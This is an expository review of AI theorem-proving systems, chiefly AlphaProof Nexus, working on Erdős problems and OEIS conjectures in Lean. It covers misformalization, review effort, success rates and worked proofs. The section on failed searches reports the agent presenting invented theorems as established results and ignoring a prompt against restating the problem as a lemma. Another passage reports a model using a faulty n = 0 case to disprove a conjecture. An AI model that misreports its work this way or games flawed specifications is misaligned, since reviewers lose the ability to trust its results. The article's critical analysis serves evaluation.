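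*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) calls this kind of error "semantic hallucination". In one of its examples, an AI system formalizes 3/2 = 1.5 but leaves out the type of the numbers. Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is provable. Other common errors are missing assumptions, quantifiers in the wrong place and goals that differ from the original. The paper cites Alexeev's 2025 report of many such errors in Lean versions of Erdős problems, including mixed-up variables and unstated assumptions.

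### Two meanings of "density"

The original wording of two of the nine Erdős problems, 125 and 741(i), didn't specify which kind of density it meant. In both cases, the agent first settled a version that used natural density.

For problem 125, that version requires A + B to have a natural density and that density to be positive. So the answer could be no just because the fraction of numbers up to N that are in A + B never settles on a single value as N grows. The answer would also be no for the set of numbers with an odd number of binary digits, which has no natural density even though its lower density is 1/3. Erdős's question is more interesting if it is about whether the sums can become arbitrarily rare.

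The wording then changed to "lower density", and the agent proved that the lower density of A + B is zero. This is stronger than a negative answer to the first version, because a set with lower density zero cannot have a positive natural density. But it doesn't settle every version of the question, because the upper density could be zero or positive, as participants on the Erdős problems website pointed out.

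In problem 741(i), the correction reversed the answer. The problem starts with a set A for which A + A, the set of sums of two members of A, has positive density. It asks whether one can always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density. The agent found that the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density. The agent proved that the answer is yes in that case.

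The agent's method of splitting A shows how both answers can be right. It cuts the number line into blocks, each far longer than all the earlier ones together, and assigns the members of A in alternate blocks to A₁ and A₂. Take the simplest case, in which A contains every positive whole number. Put 1 to 100 in A₁, 101 to 10,000 in A₂ and 10,001 to 1,000,000 in A₁ again. The sums then cover these shares of the numbers:

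| Numbers up to | Share in A₁ + A₁ | Share in A₂ + A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 2% |

If the blocks continue in this way, the share of numbers in each set of sums keeps returning to a large value, so both sets have positive upper density. Neither share settles, so neither set has a natural density. Splitting the numbers in this A into odd and even would give both sets of sums a natural density of 1/2, but the agent's disproof shows that for some other sets, no split does this.

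Tsoukalas and colleagues list detecting misformalizations as one of the system's uses, and these cases support that claim. Ganguly and colleagues saw something similar when their system refuted a program-verification task whose statement lacked a necessary condition. But a prover exposes a faulty statement only if it can prove or disprove it. Some of the 344 Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus failed to settle may also be faulty, and the failed searches are poor evidence of whether they are.

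The same difficulty came up outside the Erdős problems, on a question from Ben Green's list of open problems. The agent first settled a version with real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones.

### Test lemmas for the integer sequences

People had written the Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures, but Gemini translated the OEIS conjectures into Lean, so the team added an automatic test of those translations. Before trying to prove a conjecture, the agent had to prove *test lemmas*, which state that the Lean definition gives the correct first few terms of the sequence.

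One of the solved conjectures concerns the number of nonempty subsets of {1, 2, ..., n} whose elements have a whole-number average. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. A definition with two test lemmas could look like this:

```lean
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
    (fun S => S.Nonempty ∧ S.card ∣ S.sum id)).card

theorem test_1 : a 1 = 1 := by sorry
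theorem test_3 : a 3 = 5 := by sorry
```

The definition counts the nonempty subsets whose size divides their sum. If Gemini had left out the condition `S.Nonempty`, the definition would also count the empty set, because its size and sum are both 0 and in Lean 0 divides 0. `a 1` would then be 2, and the first test lemma could not be proved.

Test lemmas are good at catching errors like this, which affect the first terms. They can't show that the whole definition is correct, because different sequences can begin with the same terms. For example, if every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at one point inside the circle, the lines divide it into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5, but 31 for n = 6. A definition that doubled each term would pass test lemmas for the first five terms but fail one for the sixth, because it would give 32.

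The test lemmas also check only the sequence, not the claim about it. The conjecture about subsets gives a formula that approximates `a n` ever more closely as n grows, and a translator could define the sequence correctly but still get the formula's error term wrong. People therefore had to read the statements as well. The total of 44 includes only proofs for which a manual review found the formal statement correct and the conjecture previously unproved.

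### How much work is left for people

After the agent settled an Erdős problem, experts on DeepMind's team checked that the formal statement captured the original conjecture. Because they reviewed only the settled problems, they had nine statements to check instead of 353. These reviewers were not independent, but the team also posted its results on the Erdős problems website, where specialists could object.

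The main argument for using formal proof as a filter is that nobody has to read the failed attempts for errors. Agent D stopped after 3,000 episodes on a problem, so the 344 unsolved statements could have produced about a million episodes. When the team inspected some of the best failed sketches, it found lemmas that the agent had described as established results but that didn't exist in the literature. Each was visible in the Lean code as a `sorry`, whereas a referee reading a prose proof would have had to look it up. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues more broadly that Lean can address a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result.

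A Lean check shifts some of the work instead of removing it. Jiang and colleagues stress that acceptance by a proof assistant is not evidence that a theorem matches the intended problem, is new or matters. To judge whether a result is new, people must search the literature, and even specialists can miss something. After DeepMind shared its proofs for problem 12, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also answer the questions. The answer to problem 846 also turned out to follow from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales.

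Readers also have to check which theorem a Lean file contains. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

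How much people must read to check what a theorem means depends on the subject. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that starts from a theorem and finds the definitions that can affect its meaning, leaving out anything used only in the proof. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it reduced the number of items to read from 227 to 14. The average reduction was between 94% and 99% in three projects made up mostly of proofs, but 27% in a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions. These are reductions in the number of items, not in hours of work, and they depend on assuming that Mathlib is correct.

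The Erdős statements are among the easier ones to check. Problem 125 takes a few lines of Lean, so a number theorist who knows the language can review it quickly. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. But even a short statement can be hard to judge if the original question was vague. The Lean code for problem 741(i) expressed natural density correctly, and the correction depended on Bloom's sense of what Erdős had meant.

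## The large runs on open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues report two large runs in which DeepMind used agent D. In one, the agent attempted 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems and settled 9 (2.5%). In the other, it attempted 492 conjectures from the OEIS and settled 44 (8.9%).

The two rates are not comparable because the team attempted every available Erdős statement, regardless of difficulty, whereas Gemini had selected the OEIS conjectures as good candidates for an automatic prover.

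### The Erdős run

The run covered every open Erdős statement in Formal Conjectures as of early February 2026. Agent D worked on each one until it found a proof or reached the limit of 3,000 episodes.

The contributors to Formal Conjectures had already chosen which problems to write in Lean. Problems are easier to write in Lean when Mathlib contains the necessary definitions, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards such problems. The success rate could be higher or lower for the rest of Bloom's catalogue, and it is very weak evidence of how the system would perform in areas of mathematics where Mathlib lacks basic definitions.

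The agent's searches also vary a great deal between attempts, so a second run might have solved a slightly different set of problems. For problems 125 and 741(i), the table below gives the versions with corrected wording, which the agent attempted after settling the original ones.

The total cost of the run is unknown. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but that covers only a successful search. They call the search for solvable problems a significant investment of computing power but give no figure. Each of the 344 unsuccessful searches ran for 3,000 episodes, at least as many as any successful one. At $300 each, they would have cost about $103,000 in total, or more than $11,000 for each of the nine solutions, and the true figure could be much higher.

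### The nine statements

| Statement | Year | What the agent proved |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | There is an infinite set in which no member divides the sum of two larger members, and which has at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to every large N. |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | There is a set of the same kind with at least N^(1−ε) members up to N, for every ε > 0 and every large enough N. |
| 26 (variant) | 1995 | There is a set A, with an infinite sum of reciprocals, such that adding any k ≥ 1 to all its members gives numbers whose multiples have upper density below 3/4. |
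| 125 | 1996 | The sums of A and B, the sets with digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and base 4, have lower density zero. |
| 138 (variant) | 1981 | The difference between the van der Waerden numbers W(k) and W(k+1) grows without limit. |
| 152 | 1994 | If A is a large Sidon set, A + A has many isolated members. |
| 741(i) | 1994 | If A + A has positive upper density, A splits into two parts whose sets of sums both have positive upper density. |
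| 741(ii) | 1994 | There is a set A whose pairwise sums cover the whole numbers, but which never splits into two parts whose sets of sums both have bounded gaps. |
| 846 | 1992 | There is an infinite set of points in the plane in which any n points include at least n/2 with no three on a line, but which is not a finite union of sets with no three on a line. |

The condition in problem 12 rules out {3, 4, 5}, because 3 divides 4 + 5, but allows {4, 5, 6}, because 4 does not divide 5 + 6.

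The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue gives some k evenly spaced numbers the same colour. A Sidon set is a set in which different pairs of members have different sums. A member of A + A is isolated if neither adjacent whole number is in A + A.

The nine statements come from seven problems in Bloom's catalogue, because problems 12 and 741 each account for two. The two questions that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe as open for 56 years are both from problem 12. Erdős and Sárközy posed them in 1970. An answer to the second also answers the first, because taking ε = 1/4 in the second result gives a set that has at least N^(3/4) members up to N for every large N, far more than the multiple of √N that the first question asks for. The agent found two separate proofs because Formal Conjectures lists the questions as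 separate theorems.

Several mathematicians had already published partial results on Problem 12. The agent did not settle the problem's third part, which is whether the reciprocals of the members of such a set can have an infinite sum. Tsoukalas and colleagues think this part looks difficult.

The results for problems 26 and 138 are about variants of the original problems. Erdős had posed the variant of 138 himself, but the main question, how fast W(k) grows, remained open.

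In Problem 26, Erdős asked whether one can always add some number k to all the members of a set like A so that almost every whole number is a multiple of one of the new numbers. Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample. Tenenbaum then proposed a weaker claim, that one can always choose k to bring the share of multiples as close to 100% as one likes. The agent found a set for which the share stays below 75% for every k. This result is stronger than Ruzsa's because it also refutes Tenenbaum's claim, but Erdős had not asked about that claim.

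Adamczewski and Bloom judge that the run unambiguously resolved four of the seven problems: 26, 125, 152 and 846. Bloom's website also lists 741 as solved, although the version of part (i) that uses lower density remains open. Problems 12 and 138 still had open questions when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote their paper in September 2026. Dividing four or seven by 353 would give a misleading success rate, because the 353 statements include parts and variants of the same problems.

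A success rate gives every statement the same weight, however important it is. Bloom has criticized using the whole catalogue to measure AI progress, partly because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have already put into them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. An internal OpenAI model independently found the answer to problem 846, so at least one of the nine results was within reach of another system at the time.

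### Where the failed searches got stuck

Tsoukalas and colleagues took a random sample of the problems that agent D had failed to solve and examined the highest-rated sketches for each one. Often, a sketch left the whole difficulty of the problem in one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. For problem 125, a simplified sketch of this kind could look like this:

```lean
lemma rare_at_large_scales (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) (M : ℕ) :
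    ∃ N > M, share (A + B) N < ε := by
  sorry

theorem problem_125 : False ↔ 0 < lowerDensity (A + B) := by
  -- (a short, complete proof that uses the lemma)
```

Here `share (A + B) N` is the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that are in A + B. The lemma is that this fraction falls below any positive ε at arbitrarily large N, which is what it means for the lower density to be zero. The sketch has only one gap and Lean accepts the rest, but the agent has made no progress on the problem.

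The team added an instruction against this to the prompt, but the agent kept doing it. Such an instruction may not help much when the model can't find a way to prove the central claim, because any sketch it writes has to leave that claim unproved somewhere.

A lemma that restates the theorem can still lead to a proof. In the successful episode on problem 125, AlphaProof at first failed to prove only one goal, the claim that A + B has lower density zero, which is the whole problem. Gemini called this lemma "too monolithic" and divided it. One of the new lemmas was that there are powers of 3 and powers of 4 whose ratio is as close to 1 as needed, and another was about the gaps in A + B near such powers. These lemmas contained an actual idea for a proof, and AlphaProof could prove them.

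The team also found invented theorems, which the agent had presented as established results. The best sketches for several problems depended on them.

Both faults also raise doubts about the ratings. Gemini 3.0 Flash rates sketches using a prompt that forbids leaving the core insight unproved, but these sketches had the highest ratings. The model may have missed the problem, or all the other sketches may have been just as bad. Invented theorems are probably especially hard for it to catch, because the prompt allows gaps for standard mathematical steps and a made-up result with a convincing name could pass for one.

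Tsoukalas and colleagues don't say how many sketches they examined or how often each fault occurred, so it's unclear how many of the 344 searches failed in either way.

### The OEIS run

For the second run, the team started with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. It asked Gemini to select 500 that were non-trivial, interesting and well suited to automated proof, excluding famous open problems. An agent built on Gemini then translated them into Lean. A Lean upgrade made 8 of the translations unusable, leaving 492.

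Agent D found proofs for 44 conjectures that passed the manual review, a success rate of 8.9%. Gemini had chosen the conjectures partly for their suitability, so this rate does not apply to the 2,149 it passed over. The 44 are 1.7% of the original 2,649 conjectures, which is not a success rate because the agent never attempted most of them.

The 8.9% rate may also slightly misrepresent the agent's ability to prove genuine conjectures. The team reviewed the statements that the agent had settled, but some of the other 448 may be stated incorrectly in Lean, and these still count toward the total of 492.

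*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) traces the origins of the conjectures. They concern 444 sequences and were proposed by 127 people, though one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry lists no links or references, which suggests that few people had studied the sequence. This is only a rough guide to how much attention a conjecture has received, because even a sequence with many references can have a conjecture that nobody has tried to prove.

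Tsoukalas and colleagues also think that the two OEIS conjectures whose proofs they describe in detail had received little attention. For one of these, the formula for the number of subsets with a whole-number average, they suggest that much of the work lay in finding the right formula, and that the proof confirmed what an expert had already worked out. Such proofs can still help mathematicians who want to rely on a formula in the OEIS, even if the result would not justify its own paper.

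Outsiders can check most, but not all, of the 44 results. Adamczewski found only 38 OEIS proofs in the files DeepMind released.

### General-purpose models on the same conjectures

DeepMind published the 492 Lean statements. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, turned them into a test for general-purpose language models and released the results in August 2026.

Each model worked in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed its remaining budget. It could run Lean, Python and SageMath, a program for algebra and number theory, but had no internet access. It could prove or disprove a conjecture, and SafeVerify checked the result. Adamczewski tested three models on all 492 conjectures with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture, and also ran tests on a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200.

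| Model | Developer | Conjectures | Limit for each | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 100 | $200 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 100 | $200 | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost for each one. A second check with Comparator reduced the total to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures because of a defect in their Lean statements, and accepted solutions to two others that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

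The higher limit probably explains part of the difference between the two halves of the table. Adamczewski found that the success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Raising the limit from $50 to $200 should therefore add about six points, close to the seven that Gemini 3.5 Flash gained. The rate was still rising at $200. Adamczewski estimates that the best models would settle about 216 of the 492 conjectures at that limit, although the sample of 100 makes this uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

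The comparison doesn't show that agent D's elaborate search was unnecessary, because the models differed too. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and Claude Opus 4.8 in late May. The newer models may have been better at mathematics. They had not seen DeepMind's solutions, because their training data ended before the preprint came out.

The simpler agents also had tools that agent D lacked. Claude Fable 5 disproved a conjecture that Zhi-Wei Sun made in 2013 about the numbers 2¹ − 1, 2² − 2, 2³ − 3 and so on. Sun conjectured that it always takes fewer than 2(p − 1) of these numbers, taken in order, for every possible remainder on division by n to appear, where p is the nth prime. For n = 3, the remainders are 1, 2, 2 and 0, so it takes four numbers, and the limit is 8 because the third prime is 5.

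The conjecture fails at n = 550,172 because the remainder 63,945 does not appear among the first 17,135,926 numbers, a range that extends past Sun's limit. A model with a command line can write a program to search for such a counterexample before it attempts a proof in Lean. Agent D could edit the Lean file and call AlphaProof, but it had no separate tool for calculations.

Adamczewski ran a cleaner test of agent design by keeping the same model and trying a more complex agent, which could delegate work to subagents and keep notes in a permanent memory. It did no better on the sample of 100 conjectures. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't help either. This agent did not use evolutionary search or AlphaProof, so the result doesn't show whether those parts of agent D are worthwhile.

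The figures also count different things. DeepMind counted a conjecture only after people had reviewed its Lean statement, whereas Adamczewski used all 492 statements without further checks. Readers quickly found errors in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), a discussion on a mailing list about integer sequences. Antti Karttunen pointed out that one claimed disproof was wrong because two sequences had been confused in the Lean version. D. S. McNeil found that the Lean version of a conjecture about every positive n also included n = 0, and that the model had used this case to disprove it.

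Test lemmas can't catch the second error because it is in the claim, not the sequence. The low price was a better warning sign, as both solutions cost about a dollar or less. Adamczewski advised readers to be sceptical of any conjecture a model had settled for less than $5.

By the time of that discussion, the models had settled 160 of the 492 Lean statements across all the experiments. AlphaProof Nexus had already proved some of these, such as the conjecture about subsets with a whole-number average, but at least 116 were not among DeepMind's 44 results. An unknown number of these additional statements are faulty, like the two that the readers found.

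### Later results on the Erdős problems

The nine Erdős results come from a system that ran in February 2026, and other systems have since solved much harder problems. AI's contributions are hard to count because "open" in Bloom's catalogue means only that Bloom knows of no solution. According to Quanta Magazine, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas Day 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

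Terence Tao started a web page that tracks AI contributions, including DeepMind's nine. Scientific American reported an early count from that page, according to which AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of that help was finding solutions already in the literature.

A separate team led by Google DeepMind had a similar experience when it used Gemini to examine 700 open problems in ordinary language. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026), the paper on that work, reports that 483 of the catalogue's 1,179 problems were solved as of January 2026. By August, Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved and 652 open. These counts don't show how many of the 82 additional solutions came from AI, or how many were rediscovered rather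 than new.

The difficulty of the problems changed more than their number. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems.

That month, Bloom selected 68 of the most difficult and interesting open problems for the test that Adamczewski and Bloom call FrontierMath Erdős. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The list includes a question from problem 138, even though AlphaProof Nexus had settled a variant of that problem. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

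Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is close to AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5%, but the 68 problems were much harder than those AlphaProof Nexus attempted.

Results from outside the test soon exceeded that score. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from the large collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

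## What the proofs themselves show

Readers can check several of the agent's nine Erdős proofs by hand without knowing Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote them out in ordinary prose, and the arguments for problems 138, 125 and 12 use little beyond school algebra and remainders. These proofs give a clearer idea of the agent's mathematics than a success rate does. In its proof for problem 12, the agent used a tool that it appears not to have needed.

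### Problem 138: colouring one number at a time

A *k-term arithmetic progression* is a set of k evenly spaced numbers, and its *step* is the distance between neighbours. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N with two colours contains a k-term progression of a single colour. Van der Waerden's theorem guarantees that W(k) exists. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 138*, the documentation for the Lean statement, describes this theorem as what makes the definition possible.

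To prove that the difference between W(k) and W(k+1) grows without limit, the agent showed that

```
W(k+1) ≥ W(k) + k
```

For example, when k = 3, W(3) is 9, so some colouring of the numbers 1 to 8, such as RRBBRRBB, has no one-coloured progression of three terms. The aim is to add three more numbers without creating a one-coloured progression of *four* terms. The method is *greedy*, meaning that it colours the numbers in order and never changes a colour. Each new number is red unless that would complete a red progression of four terms, in which case it is blue.

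The numbers 9, 10 and 11 can all be red, which gives RRBBRRBBRRR. These 11 numbers contain no one-coloured progression of four terms, so W(4) is at least 12.

The method gets stuck only if neither colour is possible. Suppose this happens at a number n, which is one of the first k new numbers. Then k red numbers with some step r lead up to n, and so do k blue numbers with some step s:

1. The original colouring has no one-coloured progression of k terms, so each of these two progressions must include a new number. All the new numbers before n are within k − 1 of it, so r and s are at most k − 1.
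2. Going back s steps from n along the red progression leads to n − rs. Going back r steps along the blue progression also leads to n − rs.
3. Both progressions have k terms, and r and s are smaller than k, so neither route runs past the end of its progression. The number n − rs must therefore be both red and blue, which is impossible.

So the method can always colour k more numbers. It may be able to colour more than that, as it does in the example:

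```
number:  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8   9 10 11  12 13 14 15  16
colour:  R  R  B  B  R  R  B  B   R  R  R   B  B  B  R   ?
```

Colouring 16 red would complete the progression 1, 6, 11, 16, and colouring it blue would complete 4, 8, 12, 16. The steps are 5 and 4, so the two progressions, extended backwards, next meet at 16 − 20 = −4. This is outside the colouring, so there is no contradiction. The greedy method therefore shows that W(4) is at least 16, while the true value is 35.

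The agent's inequality is even weaker for large k. Adding up the differences gives a lower bound for W(k) of about k²/2, whereas mathematicians already knew that W(k) grows at least exponentially. But the agent's proof rules out two consecutive values ever being close together, which rapid overall growth doesn't. The proof doesn't help with another of Erdős's questions, whether the ratio W(k+1)/W(k) grows without limit, because adding k to a number as large as W(k) barely changes it.

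Thomas Bloom pointed out a more general version on the Erdős problems website. Let W(k, l) be the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in red and blue contains k evenly spaced red numbers or l evenly spaced blue ones. The same argument shows that W(k+1, l+1) exceeds W(k, l) by at least the smaller of k and l. Bloom also asked what the method could prove for more than two colours. The original bound still holds, since any two of the blocking progressions would collide in the same way. The interesting question is how much the extra colours improve it.

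### Problem 125: a share that keeps shrinking

In problem 125, A is the set of numbers that have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B is the corresponding set for base 4. The agent proved that the set of sums of a number from A and a number from B has lower density zero. *Problem #125*, a copy of the catalogue entry from before the solution, attributes the question to Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li.

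The proof uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Take a number a from A and cut off its last five base-3 digits. This writes a as 243a′ + a″, where a″ is at most 121, the number with five 1s in base 3. In the same way, cutting four base-4 digits off a number b from B writes it as 256b′ + b″, where b″ is at most 85. Then

```
a + b = 243(a′ + b′) + 13b′ + a″ + b″
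```

The digits of a′ and b′ are still all 0 or 1, so a′ + b′ is also in A + B. Every sum is therefore 243 times a smaller sum, plus 13b′ + a″ + b″.

The part a″ + b″ is at most 206, so it cannot fill the 243 places before the next multiple of 243. When a′ and b′ are both 0, this leaves the gap from 207 to 242. Similar gaps follow the other multiples of 243, but the term 13b′ narrows them.

To measure the effect, choose a starting scale S and count the sums below 243S. The smaller sum a′ + b′ must be below S, and b′ is at most S, so the remainder is between 0 and 13S + 206. That allows at most 13S + 207 remainders for each smaller sum. Dividing the count by 243S gives

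```
share below 243S  ≤  share below S  ×  (13S + 207)/243
```

For S = 2, the factor is 233/243, or about 0.96, so at most 466 of the 486 numbers from 0 to 485 can be sums. This is a cautious estimate, because it excludes only 20 numbers, while the gaps from 207 to 242 and from 463 to 485 already contain 59.

For S = 3, the factor is 246/243. This is greater than 1, so the inequality gives no useful information. The larger the starting scale, the more the difference between 243 and 256 matters, and the proof needs powers that are closer together. For powers 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ, the smaller of which is M, the factor is

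```
( |4ᵐ − 3ᵏ| × S + (3ᵏ − 1)/2 + (4ᵐ − 1)/3 + 1 ) / M
```

When the powers are large and nearly equal, the second and third terms contribute about 1/2 and 1/3. The first term can be made as small as necessary. No power of 3 equals a power of 4, since powers of 3 are odd and powers of 4 are even, so log 4/log 3 is irrational. *Dirichlet's approximation theorem*, a result about approximating irrational numbers by fractions, then gives arbitrarily large powers whose ratio is as close to 1 as needed. So for any S, some pair of powers brings the factor close to 5/6.

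The rest of the proof repeats one step, which goes from any scale to a larger one where the share is smaller by a fixed factor. Tsoukalas and colleagues use a factor of 0.99 in their prose version, and Korbonits (2026), in *Who Verifies the Verifier*, describes the same argument with 11/12. Any fixed number between 5/6 and 1 works. Guaranteeing a share below 1% takes 459 rounds with 0.99 and 53 with 11/12.

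The scales grow very quickly. After the step from 2 to 486, the first powers close enough for another step are 3⁶⁶⁵ and 4⁵²⁷, which have 318 digits each. The share may become small much earlier, but this argument doesn't show that.

It also leaves the upper density open, because it bounds the share only at the chosen scales. The sums could become more common again between those scales.

### Problem 12(i): blocks with chosen remainders

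For 12(i), the agent needed an infinite set in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. For every large N, the set also had to have at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to N.

The agent built its set from blocks that are far apart, and assigned an odd prime to each block: 3 to the first, 5 to the second, 7 to the third and so on. Every member of a block is divisible by that block's prime and leaves remainder 1 on division by the primes of all earlier blocks. The *Chinese Remainder Theorem* guarantees that such numbers exist. It states that one can prescribe a remainder for each of several divisors, provided that no two of the divisors have a common factor. A small set of this kind, much simpler than the agent's, could begin like this:

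| Block | Members | Remainder on division by 3 | By 5 | By 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 33, 36, 39, 42 | 0 | varies | varies |
| 2 | 100, 115, 130 | 1 | 0 | varies |
| 3 | 1036, 1141, 1246, 1351 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a member a divides b + c, where b and c are larger members and at least one is in a later block than a. Let p be the prime of a's block. Since p divides a, it also divides b + c. But any member of a later block leaves remainder 1 on division by p, and any member of a's own block leaves remainder 0. Since p is at least 3, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2, which is a contradiction. For instance, 33 can't divide 36 + 115, because that sum leaves remainder 1 on division by 3.

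The other case is that a, b and c are all in the same block. The agent made each block narrow, with its largest member at most 1.1 times its smallest. The sum b + c is then less than 3a, and the agent argues that the only multiple of a it could equal is 2a. If b + c were 2a, then a would be halfway between b and c. The agent ruled this out by choosing blocks that contain no three-term arithmetic progression.

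To do this, the agent spaced the members of each block according to the set A from problem 125, which contains the numbers with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. No three different numbers in A are evenly spaced, because doubling the middle one would give a number with only the digits 0 and 2, and two different numbers from A can't add up to that.

The set A has only 2ᵏ members below 3ᵏ. Since 2ᵏ is the square root of 4ᵏ, a block with 2ᵏ members is big enough if the next block starts before 4ᵏ. The agent placed block i a little beyond 3 to the power (i+20)³. These exponents grow by a smaller and smaller proportion from one block to the next, so each block starts soon enough after the last. The first block starts at a number with more than 3,800 digits. For large N, the resulting set has at least about 0.7√N members up to N.

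### An ingredient that appears unnecessary

The condition in problem 12 applies only when b and c are both larger than a, which makes b + c greater than 2a. In a narrow block, b + c is also less than 3a, and no multiple of a lies strictly between 2a and 3a. The agent therefore didn't need to avoid arithmetic progressions.

For example, the first block of the small set in the table contains 30, 33 and 36. These numbers are evenly spaced, so 33 divides 30 + 36, but the condition allows this because 30 is smaller than 33.

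Without this restriction, the blocks can contain many more numbers. Let block i contain every number with the right remainders between 2^(i²) and 1.4 × 2^(i²). The sum of two members of a block is then at most 2.8 times any third member, so the argument above still works. The required remainders keep only one number in every V, where V is the product of the first i odd primes, and the next block starts 2^(2i+1) times higher. Both factors reduce the count, but they are small compared with 2^(i²) when i is large, because the logarithm of V grows only about as fast as i log i. For any ε > 0, this set therefore has at least N^(1−ε) members up to every large enough N.

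That also answers the second part of the problem, 12(ii), where the agent had avoided arithmetic progressions in a more elaborate way, based on a construction by Felix Behrend. Behrend's construction takes points with whole-number coordinates on a sphere in many dimensions. The midpoint of two points on a sphere is inside it, so no point of the set is halfway between two others. The agent converted the points into numbers by treating their coordinates as digits. The construction appears unnecessary too, for the same reason.

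Tsoukalas and colleagues present the proof of 12(i) as an example of "the synthesis of distinct mathematical arguments", namely the Chinese Remainder Theorem and sets without arithmetic progressions. If the second ingredient is unnecessary, the proof is less sophisticated than they suggest, though still correct. Lean checks only whether each step follows, so a proof can pass with steps it doesn't need.

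The simpler version also makes it less surprising that a small change to Erdős and Sárközy's 1970 construction would answer both questions. So the answer did not require advanced tools, but Schoen, Baier, and Elsholtz and Planitzer had all published partial results without finding it.

### Problem 846: turning a graph into points

For problem 846, the agent built an infinite set of points in the plane in which any n points include at least n/2 with no three on a line, but which does not divide into finitely many parts with that property. It took an infinite list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and joined every two of them by an edge to form a *graph*. It then turned the edge between x and y into the point

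```
(x + y, x² + xy + y²)
```

Three of these points are on a line exactly when their edges form a triangle. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 4 give the points (3, 7), (5, 21) and (6, 28), which are on a line with slope 7. To keep the points of other edges from lining up by accident, the agent chose numbers that grow extremely fast, with xₙ equal to 100 to the power 4ⁿ.

The rest follows from two standard facts about graphs. One can split the vertices of any graph into two groups so that at least half of the edges run between the groups, and those edges contain no triangle. So any n of the points include at least n/2 with no three on a line. But by Ramsey's theorem, if one colours the edges of an infinite complete graph with finitely many colours, some triangle has all its edges in one colour. Dividing the points into finitely many parts gives such a colouring, so one part always contains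 three points on a line.

The internal OpenAI model that also solved this problem used the same formula. *On infinite sets with no 3 on a line* (Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant, 2026) rewrites its proof for human readers. The main difference from AlphaProof Nexus's proof is that the OpenAI proof replaces the fast-growing sequence with real numbers that satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, which rules out accidental alignments.

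Two systems found the same formula, which is less of a coincidence than it seems. On the curve of points (t, t², t³) in space, the line joining the points for t = x and t = y has direction (1, x + y, x² + xy + y²). The last two numbers are the coordinates in the proof. The three sides of a triangle with corners on the curve lie in one plane, so the corresponding points in the proof lie on one line. This curve is familiar in geometry, so both models may have started from it.

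The earlier theorem, a 2024 result by Reiher, Rödl and Sales about grids of points, also implies the answer. Vojtěch Rödl told Putterman and colleagues about the connection, and they note that one has to project the grid onto a plane. The problem was still listed as open, even though Rödl had posed it himself, with Erdős and Nešetřil.

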